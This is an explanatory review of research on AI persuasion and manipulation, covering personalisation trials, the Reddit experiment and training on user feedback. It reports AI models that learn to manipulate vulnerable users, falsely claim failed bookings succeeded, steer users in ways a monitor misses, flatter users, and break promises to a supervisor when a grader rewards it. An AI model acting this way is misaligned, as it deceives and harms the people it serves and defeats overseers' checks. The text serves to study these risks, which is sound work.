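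The accounts disagree most about agents that say only true things. ToMAP's persuader looks for the objections that its listener holds least firmly, which is compatible with arguing honestly. Suppose, however, that a user is impressed by a charity's age, which is little evidence of where its money goes today. An agent that stresses the charity's age for that reason says nothing false but benefits from the user's mistake. Noggle would call this a red herring, and manipulative if the agent knows it is one. El-Sayed and colleagues would look at what the agent left out, since they regard cherry-picking as a way of steering people's attention. When a simulated user asked TRIP what percentage of donations reaches the children, it did not give a figure. That omission is a better reason for complaint than TRIP's adapting to the user.

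*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the fifth case. A user asks whether mental health apps help, and the assistant has a hidden incentive to promote paid products. This is close to a textbook case of hidden influence, because the assistant appears to be helping while it is selling. Under Noggle's more lenient account, an adviser who earns a commission isn't manipulating anyone if they sincerely think the product is best and consider the commission irrelevant. Most customers would still want to know about the commission, which counts against judging manipulation only by the adviser's own standards.

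These disagreements affect what a developer should fix. If hiddenness is what makes influence manipulative, disclosing the sales goal would remove much of the problem, but disclosure would do nothing about a guilt trip. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that responsible development requires an appropriate concept of manipulation. Some philosophers doubt that a single definition can cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anne Barnhill's suggestion to identify the specific feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative, then ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. This approach seems more practical for dialogue agents, because false claims about identity can be banned without first agreeing on a theory of manipulation.

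### Does a good cause change the verdict?

Shen and colleagues separate whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. A good cause bears only on whether it is wrong. One of Noggle's original examples of manipulation is a fundraiser who collects for a good cause without mentioning that a very high share of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for the administrators.

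Few philosophers hold that manipulation is never justified. For example, an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems to do the right thing. A more common view is that manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. Another is that manipulation isn't wrong at all in some settings.

A charity appeal is very different from the bomb case because no emergency depends on this user and the agent has honest alternatives, such as answering the question about the percentage. If manipulation always counts against an action, the honest method is better even when the trick would be excusable. *The Ethics of Generative AI* similarly argues that a desirable goal doesn't remove the ethical problem if the process bypasses reasoning or consent.

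The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, however, argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because much of it just makes social life easier, for instance by calming someone's insecurities. And if an invented story leads someone to donate 30 cents and the money helps a child, the outcome looks good.

That calculation leaves out several things. Shen and colleagues point out that the user's vulnerability, the difficulty of reversing the action and an imbalance of power can all make influence worse. A successful appeal to someone short of money may do real outcome harm. The benefit also goes to third parties, so the fundraiser can't claim, as a doctor might, that the deception was for the user's own good. An agent can also tell its story to many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the spread of manipulative AI content could erode public trust in information systems. Donors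 who find out that the parent was a program may stop believing real parents, a loss that the success rate doesn't measure.

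## Does knowing about a person make an AI more persuasive?

The argument that tailoring makes manipulation more likely depends on the assumption that an agent can learn what works on a particular person and use this to persuade them more effectively. Most tests of this with real people have used profile personalisation, in which a language model receives data about someone before it tries to persuade them. The results seem to conflict. Models are already considerably persuasive without such data, and any gain from personalisation adds to that.

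### Persuasion without a profile

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take an online quiz for money, with ten questions and two options per question. Some worked alone, some chatted with a person who earned money for steering them to a particular answer, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful.

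Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. This fell to 62.4% with a deceptive human and 55.1% with a deceptive Claude. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first experiment only when it was deceiving people.

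Claude's lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, while the human persuaders' performance stayed steady. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A shop's chatbot that deals with the same customers every week might lose its advantage in the same way if they can find out when it has misled them.

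Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with political advertising. In two experiments with 19,145 people, seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI argued about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, talking to a model raised the share of people who supported lower tuition for these immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the average effect was 13.6 points for the models and about 5.9 for an advertisement, though the latter figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment.

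The videos lasted a minute at most, while in a typical chat the model wrote about 600 words over seven turns. So the people who chatted got far more argument, and outside a paid survey many of them might have left the chat early. The comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between the two formats, but it doesn't show that the models argue better than people do.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Results varied greatly between studies, and interactive formats were more persuasive than single messages. It includes models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are older than those Chen and colleagues tested.

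### The case for personalisation

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that personalised messages had significantly more influence than others across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for an extravert and one for somebody "reserved and quiet". People rated which advertisement in each pair was more effective, then took a Big Five personality test.

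In a repeat with 471 people, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted favoured the advertisement written for extraverts by 0.29 standard deviations more. The figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness, while agreeableness made no difference. These modest effects hardly changed when the researchers told people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, so the influence didn't depend on hiding the tailoring.

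The first study by Matz and colleagues is better evidence that GPT-3 can write for a personality type than that doing so sells more phones. A preference between two advertisements written for opposite personalities doesn't show that either would work better than an ordinary one, or that anyone would buy the phone. Their later studies used other measures.

The best-known result suggesting that personalisation makes an AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They held 600 online debates of about ten minutes each, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each of the 900 participants argued for a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political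 affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This doesn't mean that it persuaded 81% more people. Odds are the probability *p* that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

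odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose that half of the people who debate a human end up above some level of agreement, such as neutral. Their odds of doing so are 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. Raising the odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812, and converting back gives a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. The gain is therefore about 14 percentage points. It is smaller if the starting share is very low or very high:

| Above the chosen level after debating a human | After debating GPT-4 with personal data | Gain |
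|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 points |
| 20% | 31.2% | 11.2 |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 |
| 80% | 87.9% | 7.9 |

In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues put the difference at 0.36 on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In an early version of their paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people who debated a human moved 0.22 away from their opponent's position on average, while people who debated a GPT-4 that had their personal data moved 0.14 towards it. More than half of the difference therefore comes from people hardening their views after arguing with another person. Salvi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because participants wrote their own arguments first and may have persuaded themselves.

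Comparing GPT-4 with human debaters also can't isolate the effect of personal data, because GPT-4 differs from a person in many other ways. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this kind of personalisation, often called microtargeting, strongly outperformed plain GPT-4, and that this difference was significant too (P = 0.04).

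That result came from a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi and colleagues estimate that the personal data raises the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). If half of the people who debated plain GPT-4 ended above the chosen level, the data would raise that share to about 60%, but anything from 49% to 69% would fit the results, so the data may have helped a lot or not at all. Salvi and colleagues now advise caution about crediting personalisation for GPT-4's success.

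GPT-4 significantly beat human debaters only when it had the personal data, but this doesn't prove that personalisation worked. Without the data, GPT-4 still did better than humans by an estimated 21.9%, and that estimate was too uncertain to rule out either no advantage or a large one.

### Three trials that found little or no gain

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this more directly with 8,587 people in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some people got a generic message. For others, GPT-4 received between one and nine personal details, such as age, religion, occupation and party, and was told to use them without mentioning them. A third group got messages tailored to the wrong details.

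The generic messages shifted readers' opinions by 6.20 percentage points compared with people who read nothing, the correctly tailored messages by 4.83, and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The gap between the generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that tailoring helped. Messages tailored to nine details about the reader were no more persuasive than those tailored to one.

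The messages with wrong details are useful because they show whether the details mattered. On NATO, messages with correct details shifted opinion by 5.6 points and messages with wrong ones by only 1.0, so GPT-4 made some use of what it knew. But the generic message shifted opinion by 8.4 points, apparently because GPT-4 left out good general arguments to make room for ones that suited the person's profile.

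Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 used one of four approaches: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's survey answers, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. Argyle and colleagues expected each approach to be more persuasive than the one before it. All four shifted opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

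The tailored messages differed from the generic ones in wording but made much the same core arguments, which may explain why the experiments found no clear benefit from tailoring. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so a smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed.

A much larger trial did find a small benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

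They tested three ways of personalising:

- adding the person's initial opinion, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- training the model on conversations that came with such information, along with details such as age, education and party.
- using the same information to choose between possible replies during the conversation.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the studies. The average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation contributed about a twentieth of the shift.

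Other changes increased persuasion more than personalization did. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into a finished product), differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies on each turn. This added 2.32 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.

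These gains tended to come with less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling another model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. But a developer who rewards only persuasion could end up with a less truthful agent, even if the agent knows nothing about its users.

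Chen and colleagues found that the advice about facts doesn't help every model. The same prompt made some models slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so no single prompt seems to be best for all models.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

Some of the difference between the trials' results comes from their different comparison groups. The table leaves out the comparison between GPT-4 and human debaters because that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal data.

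| Trial | Data about the person | Comparison | Effect of personalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 471-person study | Personality | Advertisement for the opposite personality | 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations for three traits, none for the fourth |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic and political facts | Same model without data | Odds up 48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Generic message | −1.4 points, not significant |
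| Argyle and colleagues | Survey answers | Generic message | No clear gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons, demographics | Same model without data | +0.43 points |

The advertisement study compared messages that fit a person with messages written for their opposite. The closest comparison in Hackenburg and Margetts is between messages based on correct details about a person and messages based on wrong ones. The correct ones also did better (4.83 points against 3.12), though not significantly. Those two results alone would have looked like weak support for personalisation, but a generic message beat both.

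Sample size accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Salvi and colleagues held 150 debates for each combination of opponent and data. Based on the spread of opinion changes in the early version of their paper, the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A true benefit of half a point, like the one in the largest trial, would be too small to detect in a trial of that size, and any measured benefit large enough to be statistically significant would probably be an overestimate.

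Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the advertisement studies, argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no benefit from personalisation because they used simple demographics instead of rich psychological characteristics. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race and age strongly shape political opinion, and that campaigns have access to these facts but rarely to psychological profiles. They also denied having concluded that AI can't benefit from personalisation.

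The largest trial weakens the objection about data. Its models could read people's own explanations of their opinions, which should help more in changing those opinions than a personality score would, but the gain was still under a point. The trial didn't test personality, so the objection could still hold for traits. Even if it does, a bargaining or fundraising agent would need to know the user's traits, and language models have been bad at inferring them from short conversations.

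A strong generic message also leaves less for tailoring to add. In Hackenburg and Margetts's trial, tailoring did worst on China sanctions and NATO, the two issues where the generic message did best. On digital privacy, where the generic message was weaker, the tailored one was slightly ahead. These results fit the explanation, but the trial covered only four issues, and random variation would produce the same pattern because tailoring would look worse wherever the generic message happened to do well.

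The effect of personalising may also depend on the topic. People want different things from a phone, so an extravert and an introvert may well respond to different advertisements, but a good argument about sanctions may be good for nearly everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages moved different groups in broadly similar ways, which would leave little to gain from tailoring. In the debates with GPT-4, its advantage over humans was no longer significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions, but splitting the data by topic left few debates in each group. No trial in the table tested the same method of personalising on both products and politics.

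The models may also have been bad at tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what members of a group believe, or assume that everyone in the group holds its most common opinion. A later model with better judgement could use the same facts more persuasively. Their experiment used GPT-4 in July 2023, and the largest trial ended in May 2025, so neither measures how well the best models of late 2026 can use a profile.

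### Learning from the conversation itself

These trials mostly tested profile personalisation, whereas TRIP, UDP and ToMAP use in-dialogue adaptation, starting with no information about the user and changing strategy as the user talks. A weak effect of profiles doesn't imply that adaptation also has a weak effect, because a conversation can reveal more relevant facts. A profile might include someone's age and religion, but not that they can't afford a donation this month.

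Profiles may add so little because models already adapt to what people say during a conversation. In the largest trial, the "untailored" model could still read and answer everything the person wrote. If people explained their opinions in the chat, the model soon learned much of what the profile would have told it. The 0.43 points measure only the effect of adding profile data to what the model could learn from the chat.

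Comparing a conversation with a single message gives a rough idea of how much responding to someone might help persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a message by the same model, and the gap was 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. But a conversation also lasts longer, contains more arguments and holds people's attention. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation in a much smaller trial.

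A cleaner test would compare an adaptive agent with one that talks for just as long and makes equally good arguments but ignores what the person reveals. None of these trials made that comparison, though the largest included three partial substitutes.

One prompt told the model to draw out the person's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. It did significantly worse than a prompt that simply told the model to be persuasive. Learning about someone evidently isn't enough if it takes up turns the agent could have spent on arguments. The motivational interviews in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, which also relied on what people said about themselves, had no clear advantage either.

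Another prompt described six strategies, including storytelling, moral arguments and facts, and let the model adaptively choose any or none of them. TRIP's strategy planner does a similar job. The prompt that told the model to use facts with everyone worked best, and no other prompt beat the basic instruction by more than 1.37 points. The model therefore did at least 0.9 points worse when it could choose its strategy than when it was told to always use facts. A planner trained by reinforcement learning might choose better than a prompted model, but it would have to beat that fixed strategy to be worth training.

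The reward model comes closest to a trained planner. Given the conversation so far, it picked the reply it predicted would change the person's mind most. Unlike TRIP's planner, it was trained on conversations with real people (56,283 of them). It made open-source models more persuasive, which shows that choosing replies turn by turn can work on humans. But the chosen replies also contained more factual claims, which tended to persuade people in general, so the gain may not have come from suiting replies to the individual. Running the same system with the person's own messages hidden from the reward model would help separate the two effects.

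Political persuasion may also be a poor guide to bargaining. An argument for a policy can work on most people, but a buyer's best offer depends on the lowest price that this particular seller will accept. A buyer who knows that the seller of the road bicycle would take $150 can save money without arguing any better. A customer's purchase history might also reveal something about how much they will pay. Knowing about a person could therefore help more in bargaining than in these trials, none of which had an AI haggle over a price. The simulated results can't settle this, since TRIP's user model barely changed its bargaining scores.

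### The Reddit experiment

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers posed as ordinary members and posted more than a thousand AI-written comments. For some replies, a language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In the team's draft results, these personalised replies changed minds only slightly more often than generic AI replies did.

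The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. Nobody had consented to take part, and the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Some accounts had also used false identities to support their arguments, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers said that the secrecy was necessary for a realistic test and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Reddit condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

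## Can training produce targeted manipulation that nobody intended?

In those experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people. An assistant could learn to manipulate its users even without that instruction if its developer trains it on user ratings and some users give high ratings for the wrong reasons. Developers have good reasons to use these ratings, because they are free and reflect what customers like.

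### Why it can pay to treat users differently

Suppose a chatbot gives advice and learns from its users' ratings. Most users like honest advice and dislike manipulation, but 2% are "gameable" users, meaning the chatbot can get good ratings from them by harmful means. For example, a gambler might be delighted to hear that the next ticket will win. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

| | Ordinary user (98%) | Gameable user (2%) |
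|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1 | 0 |
| Manipulative answer | −1 | 1 |

The average rating depends on how the chatbot treats each group:

- always honest: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98
- always manipulative: 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96
- honest with ordinary users and manipulative with gameable ones: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.00

Treating the groups differently scores highest, but beats constant honesty by only 0.02 on average. The whole gain comes from conversations with gameable users, where manipulation scores a full point more than honesty. If the model can recognise those conversations, training pushes it hard towards manipulation there and away from it everywhere else.

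In practice the chatbot has to guess. If *q* is the probability that a user is gameable, an honest answer earns 1 − *q* on average and a manipulative one earns *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. Manipulation therefore pays when

2*q* − 1 > 1 − *q*, which means *q* > 2/3

Raising the probability that a user is gameable from 2% to above two thirds takes strong evidence. The odds start at 1 to 49 and have to pass 2 to 1, so a single cue would have to be more than 98 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Three independent cues that are each five times as common would also be enough, since 5 × 5 × 5 is 125. One weak hint is not enough, but a stored profile or a long conversation can supply many.

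The threshold also depends on how much ordinary users mind being manipulated. If they rated a manipulative answer 0 instead of −1, manipulation would earn more reward on average as soon as *q* passed one half.

### Four simulated services

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training actually finds this strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and put it to work in four simulated settings:

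- Therapy. The user wants to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal, and likes replies that support this.
- Booking. The user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see that.
- Advice. The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation higher.
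- Politics. The user's question gives away an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. Another language model played the user, talked with the model being trained, and rated each of its replies from 1 to 10. The system treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. A training method called KTO then made the model more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely to write ones like those in the second. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

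When every user was gameable, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and the behaviour became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested ways to avoid getting noticed. When a booking failed, the model learned to claim it had gone through, ignore the error, or question whether the user really wanted to make the trip. As an adviser, it left out the risks, and on politics it agreed with even the most extreme views.

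Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would reward bad advice, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users who would ("gameable" users) and users who wouldn't. Each user came with a short profile, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

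### What the model uses to tell users apart

A profile that describes somebody as gullible makes the task easy. In a follow-up, half of the users were gameable, and Williams and colleagues changed what distinguished them:

| Difference between gameable and other users | Result |
|---|---|
| No profile, but a revealing first message | Learned harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles |
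| No profile and an ambiguous first message | Struggled to tell users apart in one turn, but not in two |
| Identical openings, so only later replies differ | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
| A profile that differs only in favourite colour, red or blue | Learned harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles |

The colour result is the most worrying of these. A preference for red has nothing to do with being easily led, but it predicted the ratings, which was enough to produce targeting. A developer therefore couldn't prevent targeting just by deleting words like "gullible" from customer profiles. Any detail that correlates with gameable feedback could take their place, and the developer might not recognise it as a sign of vulnerability.

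When gameable and ordinary users opened the conversation identically, the model had to infer which kind it was talking to and made many mistakes. One ordinary user in five got harmful advice. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, about 79% of the harmful conversations were still with gameable ones. If only 2% of users were gameable and the model made errors at the same rates, that share would fall to about 7%, and most of the harmful advice would go to people who disliked it. Williams and colleagues therefore expect the rates to change with the mix of users.

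In one experiment, the model picked out a 2% minority when profiles described its members as gullible. In another, it picked out gameable users from their replies alone, but such users made up half the population. Neither experiment shows that a model can find a tiny minority from faint cues. Based on the arithmetic above, that would probably be much harder.

### Justifying the behaviour

Williams and colleagues also let a trained therapy model write down its reasoning before it replied, which it hadn't done in training. They gave it two versions of the same user, one with the traits of a gameable user and one without. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It was often willing to deceive users, supposedly for their benefit. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons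 for what one already wants to do.

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so these notes can't settle whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. Developers probably shouldn't rely on reading them to detect manipulation, because a search for cynical remarks about ratings would mostly have turned up concern for the user.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. These tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and whether it praises a poem more when the user claims to like it. Another test measures how often the model completes sentences with toxic text.

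Training on gameable feedback often did not change the scores, even when all users were gameable. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

This is not very surprising, because a quiz question gives no sign that the user is gameable. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors deliberately, but this behaviour arose from ordinary training on ratings.

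Testing the model on users like those in training would be more likely to reveal the problem, but outside evaluators usually don't have access to those conversations. Developers who do have access still need a judge that detects manipulation. GPT-4o-mini could identify openly harmful replies about therapy and politics, but it often missed subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

### Attempts to fix the training

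Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety examples from two public datasets into every round of training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. The models did score better on the public tests, which could leave a developer worse off, with a model that is about as harmful as before but looks safer.

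They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter the data before each training round, removing conversations in which it classified the chatbot's behaviour as harmful, whatever the user had thought of them. They tested several versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking setting, filtering backfired because the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which the judge was worse at spotting. This happened even though the judge could see that the booking tool had failed and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

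The booking result is an example of a wider problem. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Their alternative, GRAFT, lets the model learn from detected cheating but confines those changes to a separate set of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), which the developer deletes after training. In their tests, this also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned its task.

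GRAFT might suit the booking problem, because the judge there caught lies but missed steering. But Hu and colleagues tested it only on small models with simple monitors. If the monitor never catches manipulation, GRAFT would have nothing to direct into the disposable parameters.

### Do the simulations tell us about real users?

No real users gave ratings in these experiments, and parts of the set-up are artificial. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up a risky habit don't reliably become happier with their adviser. Williams and colleagues accept this, but reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does, and that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give gameable feedback. That seems plausible, since people can reward flattery, miss a lie, or like advice whose harms come later.

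They also point to a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the evaluators checking their answers. The experiment did not involve customers seeking help. A direct test with customers would be expensive, and encouraging somebody's addiction for an experiment would be hard to justify.

Training is likely to produce targeted manipulation only if there is a gameable minority of users, the model can recognise them, and other users object strongly enough that manipulating everyone would lower the model's reward. If the other users don't object, the model may manipulate everyone.

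The models were also small. Williams and colleagues got similar results with three versions of Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. A much more capable model would probably read users better, but its safety training might also be harder to overcome, and the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

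Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, about as long as those in bargaining research, but harm didn't rise significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer conversations to become a bigger risk as methods improve, which is reasonable but not yet shown.

### When user feedback went wrong in practice

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured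 sycophancy.

This supports two parts of the argument by Williams and colleagues: real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, and a developer's tests can miss it. The flattery was widespread, so it isn't evidence of targeting, and the feedback was only one of several changes. The problem probably came to light so quickly because it was widespread. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, far fewer people would have noticed, and most of those who tried to reproduce the problem would have got a sensible answer.

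### Could a bargaining or fundraising agent learn this?

TRIP's training has two of the same features: varied simulated users and a reward that doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good for them. If emotional pressure works on anxious users and annoys everyone else, the planner gets the most reward by using it only on anxious users.

Training with a variety of users can make an agent's harmful behaviour selective. If every user is gameable, training gives the agent no incentive to treat anyone well, so a developer who tries it out will probably notice the harmful behaviour. With a mixture of users, the agent can learn to target the gameable ones and behave well with nearly everyone else, including the developer.

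TRIP has less room to learn harmful behaviour, though, because it trains only the planner, which chooses from a fixed set of strategies, few of them harmful. The planner can learn to use an emotional appeal on the wrong person, but it can't invent a new strategy, such as a new form of blackmail. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, retrained the language model itself, so it could learn to write anything that pleased its users, including advice on hiding a theft.

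TRIP's menu of strategies isn't a complete safeguard, since the agent still made up a story about having children. If such stories win donations, training will make the planner choose them more often, although nobody listed lying as a strategy. METRO draws many of its moves from old conversations, so developers have no fixed list to inspect beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues measured TRIP's deals and donations but not harm, so their results can't show whether it treated vulnerable users worse. A developer could test this by giving some simulated donors a good reason not to give, such as overdue rent, and seeing whether training makes the agent press them harder or leave them alone. Penalizing donations these users can't afford would change what training rewards, but the developer would still have to watch for harms the penalty didn't cover.

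### Learning to please whoever gives the score

Training could have made the therapy model more likely to encourage gameable users even if the model knew nothing about ratings. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, where a model gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, where it acts on its reasoning about what will score well. A program that spins a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is reward-hacking, but it has no concept of a reward. The therapy model was clearly reward-hacking, but its written reasoning gives little sign of reward-seeking.

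A reward-seeking model could be harder to control. If it had learned that users' ratings determined its reward, it could infer what would please a kind of user it had never encountered in training, without having to discover this by trial and error.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The tendency is hard to detect because a model that acts to please its grader and one that acts to do what its developer intends behave identically as long as the grader and developer agree.

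The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the automated grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leaders wanted another. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the leaders wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and had to complete a coding task that was hard to finish without it.

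| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

What the grader supposedly rewarded made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The late version of the model broke its promise about as often after reading documents that favoured finishing the task as it had before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it more honest. It is encouraging that the model was so easy to influence, but this also means that its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

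The same pattern appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions were more likely than earlier ones to follow the style the grader supposedly preferred over one preferred by users or OpenAI's leaders, or required by a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other three, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

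Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one point of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

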